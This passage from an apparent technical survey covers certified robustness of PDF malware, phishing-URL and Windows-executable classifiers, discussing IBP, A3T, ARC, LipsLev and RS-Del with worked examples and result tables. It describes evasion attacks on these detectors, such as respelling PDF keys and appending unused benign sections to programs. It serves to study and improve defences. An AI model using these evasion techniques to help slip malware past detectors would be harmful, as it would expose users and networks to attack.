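Verified and estimated figures can differ widely. For the adversarially trained network, no file was proven robust to insertions in one branch, but 84.6 percent survived a gradient attack limited to such insertions. When the attack could insert anywhere, 94.7 percent survived. The 94.7 percent figure must be too high, because an attacker who can insert anywhere can also insert in just one branch. The search found less effective changes when it had more options.

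Verified figures can be too low for a similar reason. Another network, trained only against insertions in all branches, is verified as robust to them on 99.21 percent of files, but is verified as robust to insertions in one branch on only 91.86 percent. Robustness to insertions in all branches implies robustness to insertions in one, so the true figure for one branch is at least 99.21 percent.

### Attackers outside the properties

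Chen and colleagues also ran attacks that aren't bound by the robustness properties. In one, the attacker follows the gradient for up to 200,000 steps and can switch any feature on or off. The one-branch model caught 7.38 percent of the altered vectors, while the adversarially trained network caught 0.32 percent and the ordinary network caught none. The paper presents this as a 7 percent gain in robustness.

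Their own results contradict that reading. A gradient attack limited to insertions fooled the one-branch model on every test file. The unrestricted attacker could have made the same insertions, so the true share of robust vectors is zero. The unrestricted search got stuck early, since its success rate against this model didn't change after the first 60 steps.

When Chen and colleagues converted 495 of the altered vectors back into PDFs, the attack had usually destroyed the exploit. Only about 1 percent of the PDFs were still malicious and evaded the ordinary network.

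An evolutionary attack gives better evidence because it changes real files at random, keeps the most promising variants and checks in a sandbox that they are still malicious. It fooled the one-branch model on every file, but needed up to 43 changes, compared with at most two for the ordinary network. The proofs explain part of this difference. If a file has proofs for both one-branch properties, the attacker can't succeed with only insertions or only deletions in a single branch. But the proofs don't establish how many changes a better search would need. When the researchers adapted the attack to spread its changes over more branches, the median number of changes needed fell from 11 to 8.

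The monotonic classifier was much easier to fool. Moving the exploit to another place where the PDF reader would run it evaded the classifier for about 70 percent of files. The model trained against all insertions still caught 44 percent after three weeks of an attack that combined moving and spreading. Chen and colleagues say that the attack's search had stalled and needs improvement, so 44 percent is only an upper bound on the model's detection rate under this kind of attack.

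In a *reverse mimicry* attack, the attacker starts with a harmless PDF and inserts the malicious objects. The result lacks some parts of the original malware and has many new ones, a combination that none of the properties covers. The attack fooled the ordinary network and the one-branch model every time. The monotonic classifier caught 48.8 percent of the 250 files, and the model trained against all insertions caught 50.8 percent. Both had learned to resist insertions, which is probably why they did better than the rest. Chen and colleagues conclude that verified training can generalise beyond the trained properties, but the two classifiers differ by only five files.

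In *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) took the released version of the model trained against all insertions and tested it on about 45,000 newer files. The model still caught 97 percent of the malicious files, but it flagged about 25 percent of the harmless ones, up from about 2 percent on the original data. They attribute this increase to changes in ordinary PDFs over time. The robustness properties apply only to malicious files, so they don't protect against such changes.

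### Whose tree?

Subtree distance depends on the program that builds the tree. *Topological Differential Testing* (Ambrose, Robinson and colleagues, 2020) ran five PDF parsers on the PDFs in Govdocs1, a large public collection of files. Caradoc, a strict validator, accepted 21 percent of them, and the other four accepted between 95 and 99 percent. All five accepted 42,075 files, and all but Caradoc accepted another 172,796.

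These figures overstate disagreement in one way, because Ambrose and colleagues counted any error message as a rejection. Only one parser seemed to accept 261 of the files, but the others had parsed 212 of those despite printing a message. *Looking for non-compliant documents using error messages from multiple parsers* (2020) records more detail, using 955 patterns for different error messages. The acceptance rates may also understate disagreement, since two parsers can accept the same file and build different trees from it.

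The PDF classifier depends on at least three parsers. Chen and colleagues altered files with a modified pdfrw. According to Liu and colleagues, the feature extractor, Hidost, relies on Poppler. The exploits ran in Adobe's reader. If Adobe's reader finds a script that Poppler misses, the script isn't in the tree that the proof covers.

Such differences are more likely with malicious files because many are malformed. Liu and colleagues tried six existing parsers on the roughly 65,000 files in their old and new data. The standard version of pdfrw failed on 4,640 and Poppler on 632. Chen and colleagues' modified version of pdfrw did much better, but it couldn't parse 32 of the 3,448 malicious test files, and the verified figures exclude these.

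An attacker can also write the same key in different ways. A PDF reader treats `/#55RI` as `/URI`, because `#55` is the code for `U`, but Liu and colleagues note that such spellings can prevent Hidost from extracting the right path. The feature vector then shows a deletion even though nothing is missing from the reader's tree. If the attacker respells keys in three branches, even the two-branch deletion property doesn't cover the change. As with URLs, the defender needs to canonicalize the names before extracting features.

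### A tree distance for URLs

A similar distance for URLs could treat the scheme, the registrable domain, the other host labels, the path and each query parameter as separate branches. Path segments would be nested, with `/account/settings` below `/account`. Replacing the whole path of `https://login.example.com/account?id=7` would then count as one change, however long the new path was. But replacing `example.com` with a domain that belongs to someone else would also count as one change, so the distance would need a separate rule or a much higher weight for the registrable domain. Its definition would also have to specify the parser, since different parsers can place the end of the host at different points.

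Researchers have compared the structure of URLs, but for other purposes. *Behavioral clustering of HTTP-based malware and signature generation using malicious network traces* (Perdisci, Lee and Feamster, 2010) groups related malware samples by comparing their web requests. A patent, *Method and system for network-based detecting of malware from behavioral clustering*, compares request methods, paths, page names, and the names and values of parameters. *Boosting URL detection with syntactic features in spam emails* (2025) uses recurring path and query structures to recognise spam campaigns that keep changing domains. None of them uses structural distance to limit what an attacker can do, and no published robustness study seems to either.

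The most natural property for such a study would be that a flagged link stays flagged after any change outside its registrable domain. This covers a phisher who keeps the same host, but not one who buys a new domain. If the property had to hold for every link, the classifier would have to give all links on a domain the same verdict, so flagging one phishing page on a hacked website would block all of the site's legitimate pages. Requiring the property only around links that the classifier flags with high confidence would reduce the problem, but those links could still include pages on hacked sites.

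## Character-level text classifiers: proofs for rewriting rules and for edit distance

A detector can also skip hand-made features and read a URL one character at a time. A proof for such a detector has to cover changes to the string itself, including insertions and deletions that shift every later character. Researchers developed most of the deterministic proof methods on news articles and film reviews, where a typing error rarely changes the correct label. Their experiments contain no URLs, and how much of their work applies to URLs depends on the method and on the rules of the format.

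### Interval bounds on a small network

The PDF proofs gave each feature a range of values. *Interval bound propagation* (IBP) carries such ranges through a neural network one layer at a time.

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ between 1 and 2 and x₂ between 0 and 1. Its first layer computes

a = 2x₁ − x₂ + 1

b = x₁ − 3x₂

The value of a is lowest when x₁ is lowest and x₂ is highest, because x₂ has a negative weight. That gives 2 − 1 + 1 = 2. The highest value of a is 4 − 0 + 1 = 5. In the same way, b lies between −2 and 2. The network then replaces negative values with zero (ReLU), so the range of b becomes 0 to 2 and the range of a stays the same.

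If the final score is a − b + 0.5, it lies between 2 − 2 + 0.5 = 0.5 and 5 − 0 + 0.5 = 5.5. A classifier that flags every positive score therefore flags every input in these ranges.

The true minimum is 2.5. The bound is lower because it combines the lowest a, which requires x₂ = 1, with the highest b, which requires x₂ = 0, and no input has both. If the final score used −1 instead of 0.5, IBP would give a minimum of −1 and the proof would fail, even though no input scores below 1.

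Complete verification takes much more computation than IBP. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reports that it is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm is fast on every network. IBP is fast because it can leave some true statements unproved.

### Substituting one character for another

Like the domain-name detectors, a character-level network first turns each character into a vector, its embedding. If a single substitution can put any character at any position, the smallest box of ranges that covers all the results contains every string of the same length. A proof over that box would require the classifier to classify all of those strings the same way.

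*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) uses a tighter shape. Suppose each character's embedding is a single number, with `g` = 1, `q` = 2, `o` = 4 and `0` = 5, and the attacker can only change `g` to `q` and `o` to `0`. The string `go` is the point (1, 4), and one substitution gives `qo` at (2, 4) or `g0` at (1, 5). To cover two substitutions, the method doubles each shift, which gives (3, 4) and (1, 6). The triangle with corners at these two points and (1, 4) contains `q0`, which is at (2, 5), halfway along one side.

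In general, if x is the original string and xₘ is the result of one substitution, the shape for up to δ substitutions has a corner at x and others at

x + δ(xₘ − x)

The program runs only the corners through the first layer, records the lowest and highest results, and applies ordinary IBP to the remaining layers. If the first layer computes x₁ − x₂, the three corners give −3, −1 and −5, so the range is −5 to −1. The four real strings give values between −4 and −2, so the range is somewhat too wide but contains all of them.

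Huang and colleagues tested small convolutional networks on SST, a set of film review sentences labelled as positive or negative, and on AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic. Each character could change to one neighbour on an American keyboard. This kept the number of altered strings low enough to try them all and calculate robust accuracy exactly instead of bounding it, though a single review sentence still had up to 1,436,026 versions with three typing errors or fewer.

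The table gives accuracy in percent, with up to three errors in reviews and up to two in news. HotFlip is the gradient attack that also fooled the domain-name detectors.

| Data and training | No errors | Errors chosen by HotFlip | Every allowed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| Reviews, adversarial | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| Reviews, trained with IBP | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
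| News, ordinary | 89.5 | 75.4 | 65.1 |
| News, adversarial | 90.5 | 85.5 | 81.6 |
| News, trained with IBP | 87.6 | 87.1 | 87.1 |

On reviews, testing with HotFlip attacks made the adversarially trained network appear almost three times as robust as it was. When a network was trained against the IBP bounds, as in the PDF study, its worst-case accuracy under attack was nearly equal to its ordinary accuracy. The proofs also required much less computation, since IBP checks a sentence in two passes through the network. For networks trained in other ways, the bounds were too loose to prove much.

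The method works unchanged with any list of single substitutions. For URLs, a table of look-alikes such as `o` and `0` could therefore replace the keyboard table, and the defender could leave out substitutions in the registrable domain because they can lead to someone else's site.

Insertions and deletions are a bigger obstacle. Adding an `x` in front of `/login` changes the character in all six positions and adds a seventh, for which the box has no range. The stretching step also fails. Two substitutions in different places shift the embedding by the sum of their separate shifts, but an insertion also moves the characters that a second edit would change.

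*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) adapts interval bound propagation (IBP) to cover one insertion or deletion by running every altered string through the first part of the network. This takes about as long as testing each string directly, and it doesn't extend to two edits, so it leaves out most of the changes a phisher can make to a path or query.

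### Rewriting rules with a maximum number of uses

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, let the defender write down the permitted changes as a short program. A specification is a set of pairs:

S = {(T₁, δ₁), …, (Tₙ, δₙ)}

Each rule T has a pattern that matches pieces of the string and a function that lists the possible replacements. The attacker may use T at most δ times. The pieces can't overlap, and no rule can alter text that another rule has inserted.

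For the phishing link `https://login.example.com/account?id=7`, a small specification could have two rules:

| Rule | Pattern | Replacement | Maximum uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a value | `=` followed by a digit | `=` followed by another digit | 1 |
| Add a parameter | `?` | `?a=1&` | 1 |

The digit can take ten values, counting the original, and the extra parameter can be present or absent, so the specification describes 20 strings. All of them parse and lead to the same host. If the phisher's server ignores the query, all 20 also load the fake login form, so the classifier should flag every one. Neither rule can change a host name, because a host can't contain `=` and ends before any `?`.

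Other rules need more care because they can change the host. Replacing `/account` with `/profile` turns `https://account.com/` into `https://profile.com/`, because the pattern matches the second slash and the start of the host. The pattern would have to include enough of the surrounding text to exclude that case.

The rules specify the admissible set's reach, and the maximum number of uses specifies its budget. Acceptance and purpose depend on whoever writes the rules. The rules describe the admissible set better than an edit ball, which would include one-letter changes to `example.com` and exclude the four-character parameter unless the ball's radius were at least 4. But like the SQL operators, they cover only part of the admissible set, so a result for these rules doesn't extend to other changes, such as renaming the whole path.

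### Searching for some changes and bounding the rest

Zhang and colleagues use their specifications in a training method called A3T. It divides the rules into two groups, because IBP can handle changes that preserve the string's length, while a search can handle any change but may miss the worst one. For the phishing link, one training step would work as follows:

1. The defender assigns the rule that changes a digit to IBP and the rule that adds a parameter to the search.
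2. The program applies the second rule in the permitted ways and keeps the few strings on which the classifier does worst. Here there are only two candidates, the link with the extra parameter and the link without it.
3. Around each of these strings, the program computes interval bounds that cover all ten digits.
4. It trains the network to reduce the largest error that any of these bounds allow.

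The result of step 4 may be lower than the true worst error, because the search can miss a string, or higher, because the bounds are loose. A3T therefore proves nothing about a network, although it does make the network more robust. Zhang and colleagues measured the improvement by testing every string in each specification.

This was feasible only for small specifications. For news articles, the specifications allowed two uses of each rule, all within the first 30 or 35 characters. For reviews, they allowed one use of each rule anywhere in the sentence. Four deletions and one substitution anywhere in a string of 300 characters would give more than 20 billion strings.

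The table gives exact robust accuracy, in percent, for character-level networks. Every specification combines keyboard substitutions with one other kind of change. The A3T column is for the version that tries every candidate in the search step.

| Data and other change | Ordinary training | Training on HotFlip attacks | A3T |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, swapping neighbouring characters | 60.1 | 84.9 | 86.8 |
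| News, deletion | 62.5 | 82.7 | 86.2 |
| News, insertion | 59.0 | 82.6 | 86.5 |
| Reviews, deletion | 25.8 | 38.0 | 44.8 |
| Reviews, insertion | 24.4 | 33.4 | 55.2 |

Averaged over the study's nine specifications, three of which were for networks that read whole words, A3T scored 20.3 percentage points higher than ordinary training and 6.7 points higher than training on HotFlip attacks. With A3T, accuracy on unaltered text stayed close to 87 percent for news but fell from 77.0 to about 72 percent for reviews.

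The review figures are probably the better guide for URLs, because URLs are short and a phisher can edit anywhere after the host. The news experiments confined edits to the start of the text. In a URL, that is mostly the scheme and host, which a phisher who keeps the same registrable domain has the least freedom to change.

Testing with HotFlip again overestimated robustness. When deletions were allowed in reviews, the network trained by A3T withstood the HotFlip attack on 62.5 percent of sentences but was actually robust on only 44.8 percent.

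### Proofs for networks that read in sequence

A year later, the same researchers produced a method that does give proofs. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) applies the same kind of specification to recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time. The network stores what it has read so far in a *state*, a list of numbers whose length never changes, so a longer or shorter string doesn't cause the difficulty it caused for a fixed box of ranges.

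The ARC method avoids testing each string separately. Strings with the same beginning leave the network in the same state, so ARC computes that state only once. It also merges different states if their strings have reached the same point in the original string, have the same length so far, and have used each rule the same number of times.

Suppose the attacker deletes one hyphen from the path `/a-b-c`. Just before the `c`, the altered string is either `/ab-` or `/a-b`. If the model's state is a single number, 0.2 for one string and 0.6 for the other, ARC replaces both with the range 0.2 to 0.6 and processes the `c` once for the whole range. The range can make the bound looser because it includes values that neither string produces, such as 0.4.

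With the merging, the work grows in proportion to the length of the string, even though the number of altered strings grows exponentially. ARC must still track each combination of rule uses separately, so two rules with up to two uses each give nine combinations. If every final state in the resulting ranges leads to the correct class, the network is certain to classify every string in the specification correctly.

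Of the methods tested on ordinary text, ARC fits URLs most directly. ARC requires each rule to match a fixed number of symbols and replace them with a fixed number. Both rules in the URL specification meet this requirement, since one substitutes two characters for two and the other substitutes five for one. A defender could therefore use ARC to seek a proof over exactly those 20 strings, or over a much larger specification that also leaves the registrable domain unchanged. The detector would have to be a recurrent network, and the defender would probably have to train it with the bounds, as Huang and colleagues did with IBP.

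ARC also covers recurrent networks that take trees as input, with rules such as removing a leaf. A parsed URL is a tree, so one such rule might remove a whole query parameter of any length.

### One bound for every kind of edit

Abad Rocamora and colleagues' method, *LipsLev*, needs no list of rules. It calculates the most that any single insertion, deletion or substitution can change the classifier's scores.

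Let the *margin* g be the score of the predicted class minus the score of another class. If one edit can change the margin by at most G, then k edits can change it by at most kG. The prediction is therefore safe up to a radius of

k = ⌊g / G⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With more than two classes, the smallest result counts. With a margin of 2.7 and G = 1, the radius is 2. One edit leaves a margin of at least 1.7 and two leave at least 0.7, but a third could lower it to −0.3 and change the prediction. (If the division comes out exactly, the last edit could produce a tie, so the safe radius is one less than the formula gives.)

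LipsLev finds G by bounding the effect of each layer and multiplying the bounds. This requires a measure of distance between the lists of vectors that pass from layer to layer, because ordinary edit distance applies only to characters. The *ERP distance* extends edit distance to vectors by assigning each edit a penalty. The penalty for inserting or deleting a vector is the vector's size, and the penalty for replacing one vector with another is the distance between them. The distance between two lists is the smallest total penalty of any sequence of edits that turns one list into the other.

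The bound for each part of the network follows from its weights:

- For the embedding, it is the size of the largest character vector or the greatest distance between two of them, whichever is larger.
- For a convolutional layer, which slides a window of several characters along the string, it is the sum of the largest effects that a character can have at each position in the window.
- For the last layer, it is the size of the difference between the weights of the two classes.

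If these bounds were 2, 1.5 and 3, G would be 9, and a margin of 2.7 would give a radius of 0. With ordinary training on the film-review data, G was between 129 and 2,850, depending on the vector norm, and likewise no sentence was certified against even one edit.

LipsLev therefore divides each layer's output by that layer's bound during training, which keeps G at 1 or below. This lowered accuracy on held-out film reviews from 86–89 percent to 63–67 percent. A classifier that gives every review the same answer scores 55.7 percent.

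The best AG-News network classified 74.80 percent of the articles correctly. The table gives the share, in percent, that it still classified correctly after edits, as measured or proved in four ways:

| Method | Distance 1 | Distance 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Charmer, an attack (upper bound) | 62.20 | 46.47 |
| Testing every string (exact) | 62.07 | Too slow |
| LipsLev (lower bound) | 38.80 | 13.93 |
| Adapted IBP (lower bound) | 29.10 | Not possible |

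At distance 1, about 23 percent of the articles were robust but not certified by LipsLev. At distance 2, the true share of robust articles could be anywhere from 13.93 to 46.47 percent. LipsLev certified a larger share of texts than adapted IBP on this data, but a much smaller share on two sets of film reviews. For one of the IMDB networks, LipsLev certified 31.37 percent of the reviews as robust to one edit, compared with 61.50 percent for IBP.

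With the best network, LipsLev was about 3,000 times as fast as testing every string, taking about 0.01 seconds per article instead of 29. The speedup of four orders of magnitude claimed in the paper's abstract matches another of the AG-News networks, for which LipsLev took 0.0015 seconds instead of 16. LipsLev computes the radius in the same pass as the classification, so a mail gateway could attach a radius to its verdict on every link, including links that no test set contained.

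That radius would probably be small for URLs, which are short (the example link has 38 characters). The news articles with a certificate for one edit had 259 characters on average, and those without had 228. Among film reviews, the averages were 127 and 98. Testing every string showed the same tendency, so short texts are less robust as well as harder to certify. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that one character matters less to the meaning of a longer text. The network also sums its evidence over all positions, so a longer text can have a larger margin, while the limit on the effect of one edit stays the same.

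LipsLev also treats an edit to the host like any other edit, so a certificate for a phishing link covers legitimate domains with similar names too.

The architecture is also a limitation. The theory covers convolutional networks of any depth, but the experiments used a single convolutional layer. Transformers, such as the URLTran phishing detector, have no finite G in general, and most also group characters into larger units before processing them. *AdaptDel* (2025) belongs to a family of methods that classify many randomly shortened copies of the input. These methods work with any architecture, but their certificates hold only with a stated probability.

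### Strings that are both close and valid

The edit ball around a host name contains many strings that no browser would accept. If the classifier misclassifies even one of them, a proof for the whole ball fails, though a proof for the valid strings alone could still succeed.

A *finite automaton* can describe this smaller set compactly. It has a fixed number of states, reads a string one character at a time, changes state as it reads, and accepts or rejects the string at the end. The sets of strings that finite automata recognise are called *regular languages*, and the set of strings within k edits of a given string is one of them.

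For `example` and one allowed edit, the state can record how many of the seven original characters the machine has processed and whether it has used the edit, which gives 8 × 2 = 16 states. If the next character matches, the machine moves forward without using the edit. A substitution uses the edit and moves forward, an insertion uses the edit without moving forward, and a deletion uses the edit and moves forward without reading a character. The machine accepts the string if it can finish at the end of `example`.

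A second automaton can enforce the rule for host labels with three working states: nothing read yet, last character a letter or digit, and last character a hyphen. It rejects a hyphen at the start and accepts only if the last character is a letter or digit. The limit of 63 characters doesn't matter for strings this close to `example`. Running both automata side by side takes at most 48 pairs of states and accepts exactly the strings that both accept. In lower case, these are `example` and its 544 valid neighbours.

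This set still includes other people's domains. If the phisher keeps the same host, a third automaton could check that the registrable domain in the full URL is still `example.com`. If the server also returns the fake form for every address on the domain, the combined automaton accepts exactly the phishing links within the edit limit.

URLs suit this approach because the IETF's grammar for them doesn't allow unlimited nesting, which a finite automaton can't track. SQL queries, by contrast, can contain brackets within brackets to any depth, and PDF files can contain dictionaries within dictionaries.

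A proof for a recurrent network could follow ARC's method, keeping one range of network states for each state of the combined automaton and merging ranges wherever two paths meet. None of the studies discussed here computes a certificate over the intersection of an edit ball and a format, for URLs or anything else. Huang and colleagues use lists of substitutions, A3T and ARC use rewriting rules, and LipsLev covers the whole ball. For one edit to a short label, a defender can test all 544 names directly. The automaton would be more useful for longer strings and larger distances, but merging would also make the ranges less precise in those cases.

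Interval methods also cover another kind of invalid input. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) describes the *embedding gap*, which is that usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in a verified region correspond to valid sentences. For example, only four of the infinitely many points in the triangle around `go` correspond to strings that the attacker can produce. The paper reports that smaller regions were easier to verify but contained fewer new sentences. Regions built from reworded versions of a sentence were easier to verify and contained more new sentences than regions of a fixed shape around its vector. For URLs, this favours building the region from real variants of a link.

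They also warn that a verified region can contain a sentence that belongs to another class. In their example, a region for questions that ask whether the speaker is human might include "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", and the proof would then guarantee a wrong answer. The same would happen if the region around a phishing domain included a legitimate one.

### Checking networks against a regular grammar

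An earlier study combined edit distance with regular languages, but it tested strings instead of computing bounds. In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (2018), Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained five kinds of recurrent network on the seven Tomita grammars, which are simple regular languages of 0s and 1s. One grammar accepts only strings of 1s, another accepts any string without `000`, and another requires an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s.

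They define an *average edit distance* to describe how close the accepted and rejected strings are. For each string of a given length, they find the distance to the nearest string of the same length with the other label. They average these distances separately over the accepted and the rejected strings, take the mean of the two averages, and let the length grow.

For the grammar that accepts only 1s, one edit can turn an accepted string into a rejected one, but a typical rejected string of length 14 has seven 0s to replace. The average number of edits needed to change the label is therefore (1 + 7)/2 = 4, and it grows without limit with string length. For the grammar with even counts, the average is always 1, because changing any one character reverses the label. On such a grammar, a classifier that gives the same label to every string in an edit ball of radius 1 must misclassify at least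 one of them. Host names may be close to this case.

Wang and colleagues also extract an automaton from each trained network. They record the network's states as it reads strings, group similar states into clusters, keep the most frequent transitions between clusters, and simplify the result. With a *second-order* network, which multiplies inputs by stored states, this method recovered the correct automaton in 75 percent of attempts on average. The rate was 100 percent for the grammar of 1s and 50 percent for the hardest grammar.

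They then tested robustness on three of the grammars with random strings of 200 characters, much longer than the training strings. For each string that the network classified correctly, they generated the strings within one edit, discarded those whose true label had changed, and checked whether the network misclassified any of the rest. Most networks made few or no errors. But the Elman network, a simple type, was robust on only 4 percent of the accepted strings for one grammar, although it had learned the short strings well.

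A test on host names would also need to discard strings whose true label has changed. This is much easier with a Tomita grammar, which determines the correct label, than with the grammar of a URL, which determines only whether the string is valid and not who owns the host. The paper's test covers only the sampled strings and their neighbours, so it is not a proof for all inputs, despite the word "verification" in the title.

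An extracted automaton could in principle provide an exact proof. A program could intersect the edit ball, the format and the set of strings that the automaton classifies as harmless. If the intersection is empty, no valid string within the edit limit evades the automaton. But the automaton may behave differently from the network. When Wang and colleagues mislabeled four training strings, one network and its extracted automaton agreed on only 40 percent of the test strings for one grammar. Even full agreement on a test set wouldn't be enough, because the proof would apply to the network only if the two agreed on every valid string within the edit limit.

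## Executable files: certificates from random deletion

LipsLev multiplies bounds on the layers of a network, so it works only for architectures whose layers somebody has analysed. *Randomised smoothing* needs only the network's answers. It builds a new classifier around an existing one, called the base classifier, in three steps:

1. Make many randomly altered copies of the input.
2. Run the base classifier on each copy.
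3. Return the class that most of the copies receive.

A small change to the input only slightly changes how often each possible copy appears, so it can only slightly shift the vote. If one class wins by a wide enough margin, no small change can reverse the result, whatever the base classifier is.

For images, the usual alteration is random noise added to pixel values, but bytes and characters can't change by small amounts. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) therefore deletes bytes at random, each with probability p and independently of the others. (This is a different group from the Huang and colleagues who studied keyboard errors.)

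### Why deletion also covers the other edits

RS-Del only deletes, but its certificates cover insertions and substitutions too. The proof relies on the *longest common subsequence* of two strings, which is the longest string that deletions alone can produce from both.

Suppose an attacker changes `login` to `lokin`. Their longest common subsequence is `loin`. When random deletion removes the `g` from `login` or the `k` from `lokin`, a random subsequence of `loin` remains, with the same distribution in both cases.

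Now suppose that the base classifier flags a random copy of a malicious string with probability m, and the attacker substitutes r characters.

- All r of the affected characters disappear from a copy with probability p^r.
- Copies that keep at least one of them have a total probability of 1 − p^r. Even if the base classifier flags all of those, flagged copies without any of the r characters must still have a probability of at least m − (1 − p^r).
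- The altered string produces these last copies just as often as the original does.

The probability m′ that the base classifier flags a copy of the altered string is therefore

m′ ≥ m − 1 + p^r

The verdict is safe as long as the right-hand side is at least one half, which gives a certified radius of

r = ⌊log(1.5 − m) / log p⌋

If the attacker inserts r characters instead, random deletion removes all of them with probability p^r, leaving a copy of the original, so m′ is at least m × p^r. If the attacker deletes r characters, m′ is at least 1 − (1 − m)/p^r. The paper counts edits from the altered string back to the original, so its table swaps these two cases. Substitution has the lowest bound of the three, and Huang and colleagues prove that no mixture of edits has a lower one, so the formula for r holds for any combination.

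Calculating m exactly would require checking every possible copy, and the number of copies doubles with each additional byte. The researchers instead use 1,000 random copies to choose the class and another 4,000 to calculate a lower limit for m with 95 percent confidence, so the certificate also holds with 95 percent confidence. If the lower limit is below the required share of the vote, the classifier abstains. Testing every file within 128 edits directly would take more than 10³⁰⁸ runs.

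Even if every copy gets the same verdict, the radius can't exceed log(0.5)/log(p), where p is the deletion rate. At a rate of 99.5 percent, this limit is 138 bytes, regardless of the file's size.

### Windows malware

Huang and colleagues applied RS-Del to MalConv, a convolutional network that reads a Windows program as raw bytes. They trained the network on shortened copies of programs, because smoothing generally works badly with a network trained only on complete inputs.

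The researchers used two datasets. Sleipnir2 has 13,904 test files, with malware from a public repository and harmless programs from a computer on which the researchers had installed over 300 software packages. VTFeed has 27,832 test files, which came from the scanning service VirusTotal over two weeks in 2020. A VTFeed file counted as malware if at least 40 of 68 antivirus products flagged it and as harmless if none did. The dataset leaves out files flagged by 1 to 39 products, so it is easier to classify than the files a real detector receives.

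The researchers adjusted the base classifier so that it flags about 0.5 percent of harmless files as malicious. The table gives accuracy on unaltered files and the median certified radius.

| Data | Bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median radius, in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | None | 98.9% | No certificate |
| Sleipnir2 | 90% | 97.1% | 6 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 |
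| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 |
| VTFeed | None | 98.9% | No certificate |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 |

With 99.5 percent of the bytes deleted, 91 percent of the Sleipnir2 files were both classified correctly and certified against 128 edits. On VTFeed, even a deletion rate of 99 percent lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points, so the small loss of accuracy on Sleipnir2 may be close to the best case.

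The median radius of 137 is just below the maximum of 138, so for at least half the files, more than 99.6 percent of the copies received the same verdict.

The network recognises malware from surprisingly little of each file. A radius of 137 bytes was typically 0.06 percent of the file, which implies a file of about 250,000 bytes and copies of about 1,250 bytes. Huang and colleagues offer two explanations. The more convincing one is that some clues survive heavy deletion, such as the size of the file and how often each byte value occurs, though an attacker can change both by adding bytes. The other is that the 1,000 copies together include almost the whole file, even at a deletion rate of 99.9 percent. At that rate they include only about 63 percent of it on average, and the base classifier sees each copy separately.

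The method is slow. Certifying the Sleipnir2 test set at a deletion rate of 95 percent took 65 hours of computing, or about 17 seconds per file. Running the ordinary network on the whole set took five minutes.

### Protecting only the alarms

To make its alarms more robust than its all-clears, RS-Del can flag a file when a share t of its copies look malicious, where t can be lower than one half. The certified radius of a flagged file is then

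r = ⌊log(1 + t − m) / log p⌋

With t set to 5 percent and 99.5 percent of the bytes deleted, the median radius rose from 137 to 578 bytes for malware and fell from 137 to 10 bytes for harmless files. The detector still missed about 7 percent of malware. False alarms stayed at 0.5 percent because the researchers readjusted the base classifier to flag individual copies less often.

The researchers also tried deleting whole machine instructions, which they identified with the disassembler Ghidra. At a deletion rate of 99.5 percent, accuracy was 96.8 percent and the median radius was 137 instructions. This covers more bytes, since one instruction can have several. However, the certificate counts edits to the disassembler's output. Changing one byte in the file can alter how the disassembler divides the bytes that follow, so it may count as several edits.

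### Attacks larger than the certificate

Huang and colleagues also tested five published attacks that edit a program without changing what it does. The table gives the median number of bytes edited and the percentages of detected malware that evaded the ordinary network and RS-Del. The Disp and Slack figures are for attackers who could use the network's gradients.

| Attack | What it changes | Size | Sleipnir2: ordinary, RS-Del | VTFeed: ordinary, RS-Del |
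|---|---|---|---|---|
| HField | Header fields that don't affect how the program runs | 17 bytes | 0.6, 0 | 1.0, 0 |
| HDOS | Header bytes that modern Windows ignores | 58 bytes | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Disp | Moves code to a new section and fills the gap with instructions that do nothing | 17.2 KB | 73.8, 56.7 | 94.1, 74.5 |
| Slack | Overwrites unused space | 34.7 KB | 57.9, 85.3 | 96.0, 43.9 |
| GAMMA | Appends sections copied from harmless programs | 2.10 MB | 99.2, 54.1 | 76.2, 100 |

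These tests used a deletion rate of 97 percent, which limits the certified radius to 22 bytes. Only HField typically stays within that limit, and it rarely fooled even the ordinary network. The three attacks that worked are far outside the limit, and the smallest of them is more than a hundred times the 137-byte radius.

RS-Del still made some of the larger attacks harder. Disp and Slack files prepared against the ordinary network evaded RS-Del at most 2.9 percent of the time, so an attacker without access to RS-Del would rarely succeed with either attack.

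RS-Del, however, gave no protection against GAMMA on either dataset. In the table, GAMMA's success rate on Sleipnir2 falls from 99.2 percent against the ordinary network to 54.1 percent against RS-Del. That drop reflects a poor search, because GAMMA files prepared against the ordinary network fooled RS-Del 99.6 percent of the time, and an attacker would use those files instead.

An attacker can exceed any certified number of edits by adding a section that the program's code never uses. The section can be as long as the attacker likes, and the program still runs as before. A higher deletion rate doesn't solve the problem. For a majority to survive 2.1 million inserted bytes, p^2,100,000 would have to be at least one half, so deletion could leave only about one byte in three million. About 92 percent of the copies of a 250,000-byte program would then be empty.

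Huang and colleagues call robustness to edits of thousands or millions of bytes an open challenge. They defend edit distance as a reasonable measure of effort for attacks that make one small change after another, since the distance then grows with the attacker's effort. That is fair for changes to header fields, but copying a long section takes hardly more effort than copying a short one, as with pages copied into a PDF file.

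They also argue that 128 bytes is a useful radius because conventional detection rules depend on few bytes. When they ran a set of YARA malware rules on some VTFeed files, 83 percent of the matches each depended on fewer than 128 bytes. An attacker could probably evade most of those rules with edits that RS-Del can certify against. This gives RS-Del an advantage over the rules, but it doesn't help against an attacker who is free to use GAMMA.

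### A URL of 40 characters

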